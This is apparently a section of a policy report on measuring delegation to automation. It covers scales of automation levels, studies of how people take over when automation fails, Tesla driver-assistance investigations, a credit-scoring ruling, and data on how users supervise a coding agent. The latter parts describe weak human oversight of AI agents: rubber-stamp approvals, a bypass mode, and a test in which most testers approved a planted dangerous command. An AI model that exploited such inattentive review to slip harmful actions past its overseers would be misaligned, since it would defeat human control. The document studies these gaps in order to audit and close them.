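Researchers should check that ratings behave like amounts before adding them up, but often they don't. The NASA Task Load Index, the standard measure of how hard people find a task, has them rate the task on six dimensions and combines the ratings into one score, either by a plain average or with weights from paired comparisons. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* points out that, despite the index's wide use, nobody had investigated what type of scale the ratings or the score form. If the ratings only show order, the score has the same weakness as an average of levels.

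In one test from measurement theory, raters compare the steps between levels instead of the levels themselves. A rater might say that going from level 2 to level 4 is a bigger handover than going from 6 to 7, and that going from 4 to 5 is bigger than going from 7 to 8. She should then say that going from 2 to 5 is bigger than going from 6 to 8, because the smaller steps add up to the larger ones. If she says the opposite, no set of weights can fit all three answers. The test repeats this with many combinations of steps. Raters who keep failing can put the levels in order but have no consistent sense of the distances between them, so their judgements support only an ordinal scale. If raters pass, their answers give some evidence for an interval scale, and a statistician can then look for weights that fit.

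Paired comparisons allow a similar check. If 69 per cent of people judge case Q more delegated than case P, and 69 per cent judge R more delegated than Q, each pair is half a unit apart. P and R should then be one unit apart, so about 84 per cent should judge R more delegated than P. A result near 70 per cent would mean that P, Q and R don't fit on a single line.

Some failures will come from carelessness. Salomon and colleagues gave some respondents the same pair as their first and fifteenth questions to see how often people contradict themselves. A study of automation levels would need a similar check to distinguish errors by tired raters from faults in the scale.

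An interval scale is still not enough for a tax, which needs a true zero. Level 1 is a plausible zero in the 2000 version of the ten levels, because the computer gives no help there, but the lowest level of the 1978 version already has the machine carry out the work. Raters who each pass the test can also have different weights, so that some would rank firm A first and others firm B. An average would hide this disagreement, so the regulator should publish the spread as well.

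### Weights from harm or from the person's contribution

A government that cares about delegation mainly because of its risks could base the weights on expected harm. Suppose software gets 20 out of 1,000 loans wrong, and each wrong loan costs $1,000. At level 5 the officer has to approve each loan and catches 16 of the mistakes, so the expected loss is $4,000. At level 6 she catches half, and the loss is $10,000. At level 7 she catches none in time, and the loss is $20,000. Dividing each loss by the loss at level 7 gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. This division is valid because dollars form a ratio scale.

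If an officer who works alone gets 30 loans out of 1,000 wrong, the loss at level 1 is $30,000 and the level's weight is 1.5. Level 1 then has a higher weight than level 7, so a firm whose officers work alone could lower its score by letting software make every decision. The score no longer measures delegation, though this may be the right result for a government that wants fewer bad loans. If a regulator can measure the harm in dollars, it can also charge for it directly and ignore the levels.

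Harm-based weights make more sense where the harm is rare or in the future, so nobody can observe it yet. But then there is little data to calculate them from, so the weights again come from expert judgement. They would also vary with the use, because a mistaken veto window on a spam filter does much less harm than one on an infusion pump.

The weight could also be one minus the person's share of responsibility in Douer and Meyer's model, but that share varies a great deal within one level. In their experiments, where the student always had the final choice, as at level 4, the share ranged from 43 to 85 per cent, which gives weights from 0.57 down to 0.15. Equal steps give level 4 a weight of 0.33, which is within that range but would be badly wrong for the groups at either end. A regulator could average over many workplaces to get one number per level, but if it had the records to do that,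 it could use each workplace's own figure.

### One claim or twenty decisions

Even perfect weights would not settle what to count. Suppose software proposes a payment on an insurance claim, an adjuster approves it, and the software sends the money. If the claim counts as a single decision, it is at level 5.

On closer inspection, the same claim might involve 20 decisions. The software makes 18 of them by itself and reports them only on request (level 8). These include whether the policy was in force, which photographs to use, whether the claim looks fraudulent and what each damaged item was worth. The adjuster makes one decision without the software's help (level 1), telephoning the customer to judge whether her account makes sense. The remaining decision, the payment, is at level 5.

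| How one counts | Average D, equal steps | Total, equal steps | Average D, cubed weights | Total, cubed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decision | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20 decisions | 0.72 | 14.4 | 0.43 | 8.6 |

Replacing equal steps with cubed weights lowers the average by about 80 per cent if the claim counts as one decision, and by about 40 per cent if it counts as 20. Counting 20 decisions instead of one multiplies the total by more than 30 with equal steps and by almost 100 with cubed weights. A tax on the total would therefore depend far more on the count than on the weights, and a firm that paid it would describe its work in as few decisions as it could.

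Measures without weights also depend on how decisions are counted. The share of decisions at level 7 or above is zero when the claim is counted as one decision and 90 per cent when it is counted as 20. The dominance test compares only shares, so two insurers could pass or fail it just because they count decisions differently.

Epidemiologists have less trouble here because they multiply by time. For a short illness, Turner and colleagues multiply the number of cases by the disability weight and by the duration in days divided by 365. Thirty days of illness therefore count the same whether a doctor records one spell or three spells of ten days. Decisions have no comparable measure, so splitting one into two doubles the count.

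A regulator could borrow the idea and weight each step by the time a person would need to do it by hand. Suppose the whole claim would take 100 minutes, of which the 18 automated steps would take 70, the telephone call 20 and the payment decision 10. If the levels are equally spaced, D is 0.59, and splitting a ten-minute step into two five-minute steps does not change it. This would require different people to come up with similar times, which a regulator could at least check with a stopwatch.

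Time measures labour, however, and can have little to do with what a decision is worth. Approving the payment takes a tenth of the time but settles whether a family gets $40,000. Weighting steps by money would reflect the approval's importance, and it works well for comparing a large claim with a small one. It doesn't help within a single claim, because all 20 steps contribute to the same $40,000 and somebody would have to decide how much to assign to each.

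## Does a higher level weaken human control?

A regulator could use the levels as a warning sign instead of putting a value on each decision. This would work if people became reliably worse at noticing failures and taking over as the level rose. A bank supervisor could then demand more safeguards at higher levels without calculating how much the bank had delegated. Weights based on expected harm also depend on this link between level and human performance. In the earlier example, loan officers caught fewer of the software's mistakes at each higher level, but those catch rates were invented.

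### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

The main evidence is a 2014 analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments and which Wickens cites for his ranking. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, a ranking that rises with higher levels, later stages and more automated stages. To measure success, some experiments timed how quickly people identified a fault, others counted correct decisions, and others recorded how far a process drifted from its target. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues converted the results to ranks.

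Within each experiment, they ranked the settings by degree of automation, with fully manual work at zero, and then by how well people did. In the performance ranking, two settings tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order).

Suppose an experiment has three settings, and people do significantly better at the highest than at the other two, which don't differ. That makes three pairs of settings. Two agree with the order of automation, none disagree, and one is tied on results. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by a term that corrects for ties:

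τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.82

The 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and the 2 is the number that differ in results. Onnasch and colleagues calculated a tau for each experiment and averaged the taus, weighting every experiment equally.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no change, 1 worse |
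| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no change, 1 better |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no change, 2 better |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no change, 2 higher |

The first two rows fit Wickens's prediction that more automation helps while it works and hurts when it fails. The first three averages were statistically significant, and the workload average narrowly missed significance. Endsley and Kaber's experiment with thirty people is one of the exceptions. As automation rose, participants became more aware of the situation but reported more workload, and their performance after a breakdown stayed about the same.

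Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large the effect is. If people with more automation take one second longer to regain control in one experiment and a minute longer in another, both experiments can have a tau of −1. A regulator therefore can't convert −0.34 into a weight or work out how many more bad loans an officer would miss. The method can also understate an effect, because an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as finding no difference.

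### The step from analysing to choosing

Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. The participants' expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks and the design of the display made no clear difference. Its strength did seem to depend on whether the automation only helped people assess a situation or also helped them choose what to do. In the six experiments that compared settings on either side of that boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

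They explain this with Wickens's point that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, which would also make it easier for them to take over. In the bank, software that computes a credit score leaves the officer to work out an offer. Software that suggests an offer has crossed the boundary, even though she can ignore the suggestion. Such software is only at level 4 on the 2000 version of the ten-level scale. If the boundary is real, a law that applies only from level 6, where software acts unless someone objects, starts too late.

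However, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments. The table of results in the 2014 paper gives a figure for performance after a breakdown in just two of the six, −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Manzey helped write both studies. Excluding these two also shrinks the overall average from −0.34 to −0.17. The same statistical test can't distinguish that average, from the remaining seven experiments, from zero.

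The figures for situation awareness don't support the explanation well either. Three of the six experiments measured it, with taus of 0, 0 and −0.71. Their average, −0.24, is no stronger than the average for all the experiments. In one of the two experiments behind the −0.90, people did worse after the breakdown with no measurable loss of awareness. They may have lacked practice or needed time to switch tasks.

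Wickens's robotic-arm experiment suggests a later boundary. The orange line showed people the path, which arguably amounts to choosing the action for them, yet the large loss came only with the autopilot, which also moved the arm. One experiment can't settle where the boundary is, but a regulator would need to know whether its rules should start at advice or at action.

### What happens with professionals

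Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that the four without students offered little support for predictions about complex work.

| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their own speciality | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Military personnel on an imagined future task | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
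| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |

The zeros are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown. The first study had six participants and the second had three for each degree of automation, so either could easily have missed a real effect. Still, these four studies give no grounds for assuming that the pattern found in students will hold in a power station or an airline. Leaving them out changes the average tau for situation awareness from −0.29 to −0.40, so the pattern is clearer in simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

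Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Their data came from an experiment that the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had run in 2002 for another purpose. Eight crews of three carried out test procedures on the system that relieves pressure in the plant, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Each crew ran four scenarios, and in each one a valve stayed open when it should have closed.

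The crews' measured awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation. Their handling of the failure and their workload did not change significantly. According to the theory, crews with more automation should have been less aware and worse at dealing with the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

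Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on four of their studies, does list one result as support for the theory. They report that operators found it harder to carry out the procedures and stay involved as automation increased, and that the effect was statistically clear.

The slides also describe an experiment at a French simulator, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient. Situation awareness, workload and performance during failures did not change. A summary table lists the participants as licensed operators, but according to another slide they were mostly engineers. They also worked alone instead of in crews, and didn't have to use the procedure system. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about professional operators than it appears from the table.

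A third study, from 2009, used automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched their records for moments when operators had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

In the oldest of the four studies, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how many automatic devices were active, how long they ran and how often operators replaced them by hand. Different formulas gave different orders, and almost any classification was possible. Researchers can't use the scenarios to test whether more automation weakens control unless they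 can establish which ones are more automated.

### Did the experiment test the right failure?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear experiment could not refute their theory. ("DOA" is degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is Wickens's name for the trade-off.) Their main objection is that the valve failed but the procedure software kept helping the crew. A more automated assistant that keeps working might well make such a fault easier to handle. A test of the theory would have required the software itself to stop or give wrong instructions.

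The reply defends the theory well, but it narrows what a regulator can take from the theory. If a bank's software works exactly as designed but a borrower has forged her payslips, the loan officer needs to notice the forgery as much as she would need to notice a wrong calculation. By the reply's reasoning, more automation may leave the officer better at dealing with the forgery and worse at dealing with the wrong calculation. A rule that treats a higher level as less human control would then be correct for software errors but not for forged documents.

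The second objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness by asking operators to rate how important various readings were. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The usual method is to pause the simulation and ask operators about current conditions. The operators also gave their ratings at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the measure by saying that it was sensitive to differences between scenarios and had worked in another Halden experiment. This shows that it measures something, but not that it measures what an operator needs to know in the first minute of a fault.

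Wickens and colleagues also complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings and had no measure of routine performance. The prediction concerns a trade-off, so a full test needs both sides. (In their 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning had entered a zero for routine performance in this experiment, but the 2020 paper states that they had no such measure.)

The last objection, the small number of crews, matters most for the claim that automation had no effect on how crews handled the valve. Suppose crews take longer to respond with the most automated setting than by hand, and this delay varies between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. With eight crews, the average delay would have to be about 35 seconds for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The experiment would probably have missed an average delay of 15 seconds.

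Repeating the scenarios doesn't solve this, because a crew would expect another fault after the first stuck valve, and Wickens predicts the largest loss when a failure comes as a surprise. With eight crews divided evenly among four settings, only two crews would have met their first fault in each setting.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning corrected what they called a misrepresentation, responded to all five criticisms and stood by their doubts that the trade-off occurs in complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that this remains an open question. Neither side has shown whether a higher level weakens professionals' control.

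### Attention in partly automated cars

Studies of driving have larger samples. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Each study compared ordinary driving with level 2, where the driver must supervise the car. Unlike the 2014 analysis, this one calculated the size of the differences, in standard deviations.

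Drivers looked away from the road more at level 2, by about half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. They looked more at the instrument panel and at other things off the road, and less at the road ahead and the mirrors. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favored studies with this result.

The evidence that drivers also did more side tasks, such as texting or using the radio, is weaker. The overall effect was small and came largely from three simulator samples. On real roads it was not statistically significant, and there were signs of publication bias. Mental workload was about the same in both modes, so supervising a car may be as demanding as driving it. This matters because, under the theory, automation frees people to attend to other things by reducing their workload.

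Drivers can look away from the road without losing control. In one simulator experiment with 32 drivers, those at level 2 spent more time looking at clues to what other traffic was about to do, although they also spent more time on a side task. The length of each glance also matters, and American safety guidelines treat a task as distracting if it requires glances of more than two seconds or takes the driver's eyes off the road for more than 12 seconds in total. A pooled score for where drivers look doesn't show how often they exceeded those limits.

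Vasta and Biondi's analysis can't show a gradient because it compares only manual driving and level 2. They excluded level 3 and studies that looked only at how drivers take over. Their result supports the narrower claim that drivers who have to supervise a car watch the road less than those who drive it. A legislator could use this finding to justify requiring a camera that checks where the driver is looking. The analysis doesn't show whether drivers are less able to take over at level 3 than at level 2.

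### Errors that don't look like failures

An AI assistant for loans or software may fail in a way the breakdown experiments did not test. In those experiments, the automation stopped and people had to do the work by hand. A language model is more likely to keep going and give a wrong answer that looks like its right ones, so the officer has to notice the error before she can take over. The 2014 analysis counted some such errors, including cases where people followed bad advice, but grouped them with questionnaires and other measures under situation awareness.

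People can also trust such advice too little, as the less accurate participants did in Douer and Meyer's experiments. Every participant had the same level of automation, so recording the level would not have shown this distrust or the harm it did.

A bank could test its assistant by giving each officer one of three versions. The first shows only a credit score, the second suggests an offer, and the third sends the offer unless the officer objects. The researchers would plant mistakes and count how many the officers catch. They would also have the officers assess files without software before the trial and several months later, to see whether their skills had declined. Comparing the first two versions would test the effect of moving from analysis to choice, and comparing the last two would test the effect of moving from advice to action.

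Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose officers catch 80 per cent of mistakes with one version and 70 per cent with another. The trial would need about 290 planted mistakes per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If one file in 50 contains a mistake, officers would have to process about 14,500 files with each version. Planting a mistake in one file in five would reduce this to 1,450, but the officers would soon stop trusting the software, and the trial would no longer show how they behave when the software is nearly always right.

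### A slope, a step or a cliff

Researchers have proposed three patterns for how people's ability to take over changes as automation increases.

| Pattern | Where people have most trouble | What it would mean for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A little more at every step | Duties that grow with each level |
| Boundary | Once software starts choosing actions | One main threshold, possibly as low as level 4 |
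| Cliff-edge | At the middle levels, where the machine does most of the work but still needs a person | The strictest rules for the middle of the scale |

Young and Stanton (2023) defend the third in *To automate or not to automate*. They argue that either a person or a machine should control a task, because people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and then taking over. In their view, designers should wait to automate a job until the machine can do all of it, and meanwhile use the same technology to inform people. For example, a car could use its sensors to show the driver how fast she is closing on the car ahead, and leave the braking to her. They make an exception for small sub-tasks that people could not do by hand, such as stability control.

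Their article is a short review and argument that reports no new experiment. It draws on a long record of problems with partial automation, including the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the crew's understanding of the situation did not match the automated systems' representation of it. Young and Stanton also acknowledge a serious counterargument, that imperfect driving automation could still save many lives if it crashed less often than people do. Holding it back might keep drivers in control but lead to more deaths.

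The cliff-edge view also implies that weights based on the risk of a failed takeover should rise towards the middle levels and fall again at full automation, where nobody is supposed to take over. They would fall because the system no longer depends on people to rescue it, not because people have more control. A government that wants safe roads may welcome a system that doesn't need rescuing, but one that wants people to remain able to run things themselves may not.

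The experiments give moderate support to the claim that, in laboratory tasks, people usually cope worse with a breakdown when they have had more automation, but they don't establish any of the three patterns. Nor do they show a steady decline. Ranks give the order of the levels but not the distances between them, so the averages could look the same whether people lost a little at every step or nearly everything at one. The idea that the boundary between analysis and choice matters is promising enough to test next, but two studies by overlapping teams aren't enough evidence for a general law.

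The level also leaves out things that can matter as much, such as the extra display in Wickens's air traffic experiment. A regulator who wants to protect people's ability to step in would do better to test that ability directly, by planting mistakes and timing takeovers. If one bank's officers catch 90 per cent of planted mistakes at level 6 and another's catch 40 per cent at level 5, the second bank needs attention first, despite its lower level.

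## Does the declared level match what people do?

Comparing those two banks assumes that each one's level describes how its officers actually work. At level 5, software sends a loan contract only after an officer approves it. If she approves every contract without opening the file, the bank's declared level is still 5, but its mistakes reach borrowers much as they would at level 7. Some of the best evidence of gaps between declared level and practice comes from driving, because a car often records what the driver did before a crash.

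### Drivers who stopped supervising

Tesla classes its Autopilot driver-assistance system as level 2, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the crashes, and at least ten seconds before in 19. A car at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where investigators knew how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

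The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for staying engaged, so a driver could pass the car's checks without supervising it. NHTSA partly blamed the design. Autopilot resisted when the driver tried to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, while other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. NHTSA's closing summary described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

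These figures don't show how often Autopilot users stop watching the road. A driver who notices a stopped lorry and brakes in time never enters the crash files, so the files overrepresent inattentive drivers. NHTSA couldn't establish the crash rate either, because Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police report.

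### Where the American investigations stand

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls and warnings. It had updated all but about 24,000 of them by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But a completed update doesn't mean drivers pay attention. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes and its own preliminary tests. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

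Two other investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. NHTSA opened one, covering 2.9 million cars, in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks whether FSD gives drivers adequate warning of what it is about to do, which they need to know to supervise it.

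The other investigation, into poor visibility, now covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA moved it to a more detailed stage in March 2026 after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that, in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect conditions such as glare or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in July and in August gave it more time to answer some of them (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

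Reports of inattentive drivers have continued. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter in which a congressman cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) adds that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active.

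Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further cases in federal filings in November. Redactions in those filings limit what the public can learn about the cases.

### Who decides that a car is at level 2

FSD's level matters most in California. A company that tests a feature at levels 3 to 5 on the state's public roads needs a permit and trained test drivers. It must also report crashes and how often a person had to take over. These rules don't cover level 2 features, and Tesla classes FSD as level 2.

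William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, challenged this classification in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (2022). They started from SAE International's rule that a level reflects design intent, even while a test driver supervises the car. Tesla had repeatedly told the public that it was building a car that would drive itself. Widen and Koopman therefore considered the trial version of FSD a level 4 feature under test, with Tesla's customers as untrained test drivers. If a manufacturer can avoid the level 4 classification by declaring level 2, it can also avoid the permit, the training and the reports.

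Tesla maintains that the person in the car is driving. In late 2020, it wrote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its city-driving feature was at level 2 and would stay there in its final release, because the driver would remain responsible for watching and responding to the road. It has taken the same view after crashes. When an Apple engineer died in a Model X in 2018, Tesla said the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention, according to Communications of the ACM. Tesla has also told the public that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading.

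The two sides disagree about whether the level depends on Tesla's intention for the software customers have now or for the whole project. Tesla's manuals require supervision, which supports level 2 if only the current software counts. But its promises of a car that needs no driver are strong evidence against level 2 if the whole project counts. A road test would not settle this, because a car that drives perfectly for a month could still be level 2 if its maker designed it for constant supervision.

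The department at first accepted Tesla's classification, but told the company in early 2022 that it was reconsidering. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance features deceptively, but that case concerned the features' names, not their level. FSD is still officially level 2.

Federal regulators have also noticed a mismatch. NHTSA told Tesla that one function appeared to recommend turning on FSD when the driver might be unable to supervise it. NHTSA was concerned that this implied autonomy above level 2.

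Even if everyone accepted the label, it would be a poor measure of how much driving people delegate. Some owners use FSD for 95 per cent of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Another owner might use it once a month in a car at the same level. The amount of supervision can also differ between countries. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, citing the news site Electrek, reports that the Netherlands approved a version with earlier warnings for distracted drivers, while Tesla relaxed its reminders in the United States.

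A regulator measuring how much drivers delegate to a driving system would learn more from how many miles they drive with it on, and how long they look away while it is on, than from its declared level.

### When a lender follows the score

A court has already considered more than who formally makes a decision about a person. The case began when a German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

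If a person at the bank made the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers solely automated decisions, did not apply to SCHUFA. On the ten-level scale, that arrangement resembles level 4 at most.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. It also relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low, so the calculation significantly affects the applicant.

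The Court was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender generally doesn't know how the agency produced the score. The agency, which does know, would have no duty under Article 22 to explain.

The ruling did not ban credit scores or make every score an automated decision. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

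It also gave no percentage for "strongly", and one overall percentage could mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores and approves 60 of 100 with high scores. Its officers depart from the score in 21 per cent of cases, so they seem fairly independent of it. But for an applicant with a low score, the score is close to a final decision. An auditor would need separate figures for low and high scores.

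The officers may have made the 98 refusals automatically, or they may have read each file and concluded that the score was right. A regulator who wants to know whether people still exercise judgement needs to find out which they did, although the Court's test doesn't require this, because the applicant depends on the score either way.

### How people supervise an AI agent

AI agents produce much more detailed records of supervision than lenders usually do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on automatic approval.

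Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when they see a problem. That is plausible, but the experienced users in the sample had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the following February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

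People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was analysing a message that a person had written earlier. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds on what its records show. It also can't see later reviews in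 a customer's own system.

All these results come from one company's models and mostly from software engineering, where people can test the agent's work before using it. They still show that a product's default setting reveals little about how much its users delegate. Two people may both use Claude Code, but one who approves every action is near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale, while one who only watches is at the top.

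### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual approval of Claude Code's actions with an automated check as the default on several plans. To justify the change, it reported that users had approved 97 per cent of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions had started in a mode that bypassed them (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

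An approval rate of 97 per cent could mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is reading the requests. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 requests, and their reviewers never reject a good one.

| | Reliable agent, attentive reviewer | Unreliable agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken proposals | 30 | 200 |
| Mistakes caught | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Mistakes approved | 0 | 170 |

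The approval rates are identical because each reviewer rejected 30 proposals. Telling the cases apart requires knowing the catch rate, the share of mistakes that the reviewer notices. It is 100 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second. Dividing the 30 rejections by the catch rate gives the number of mistakes, which is 30 in the first case (30 / 1) and 200 in the second (30 / 0.15).

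In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6 per cent refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which suggests that inattention was part of the problem.

Users also reject harmless commands that they don't want, so this result can't be combined with the 97 per cent to estimate how many of Claude Code's requests are dangerous. Dividing the 3 per cent of rejections by 13.6 per cent gives more than a fifth, but that assumes every rejected command was dangerous. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

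Anthropic had an interest in finding that people review badly, because it was promoting an alternative. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests wear people out and that clicking "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about protection from malicious instructions.

Other evidence can help distinguish a reliable agent from an inattentive reviewer. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission, so they evidently don't click "yes" to everything. But a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another. A more direct test is to give a second reviewer a random sample of approved actions and plenty of time to check them. If she finds many mistakes, the first reviewer was missing them.

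### What an auditor could check

An auditor could start with the log of overrides, the cases where a person rejected or changed what the software proposed. The log has to include the original proposal, what the person could see and the final result. Storing these records costs little, but a bank with software from several suppliers may have to pay to connect the suppliers' systems. The records also need consistent labels. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

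A firm could fill its log with meaningless overrides. The loan officer might change an offer from $9,000 to $9,010, or the software might produce a few absurd offers for her to reject. The auditor should therefore check whether the overrides changed anything important and whether they improved the result.

The time spent on each review is also easy to measure, since most software records when someone opens a file and when she approves it. If an officer approves 240 contracts in an eight-hour day, she spends at most two minutes on each on average. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she could have read no more than 48 of them properly. The main difficulty is finding out how long a proper review takes, because an experienced officer may need much less time for a familiar kind of loan. Staff may also object to an employer timing everything they do.

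A very short recorded review time is good evidence that nobody read the file, but a long one is weak evidence that someone did, because the time is easy to lengthen. Firms can disable the "approve" button for ten minutes, or officers can leave files open over lunch.

Seeded errors, which the auditor plants among ordinary cases, give the most direct evidence but take the most work. If each planted loan file takes half an hour to prepare and ten minutes to review, 100 of them take about 67 hours. If the officers catch 80, their true catch rate probably lies between about 71 and 87 per cent. That is precise enough to tell careful officers from those who catch 15 per cent, but not a bank at 80 per cent from one at 75.

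The auditor must also ensure that a missed error does no harm. Anthropic's researchers did this by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it. A bank would need a similar safeguard before any contract reached a customer. Nobody can safely put a stopped lorry in front of a driver on a public road, so regulators would have to use simulators and test tracks, along with cameras that record where drivers look in normal use.

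A firm that runs its own test could warn the staff, choose obvious errors or schedule the test for the start of a shift, when people are fresh, so an outside auditor should choose the errors and spread them through the day without announcing them. Even then, officers may learn to recognise planted files if the files share a template.

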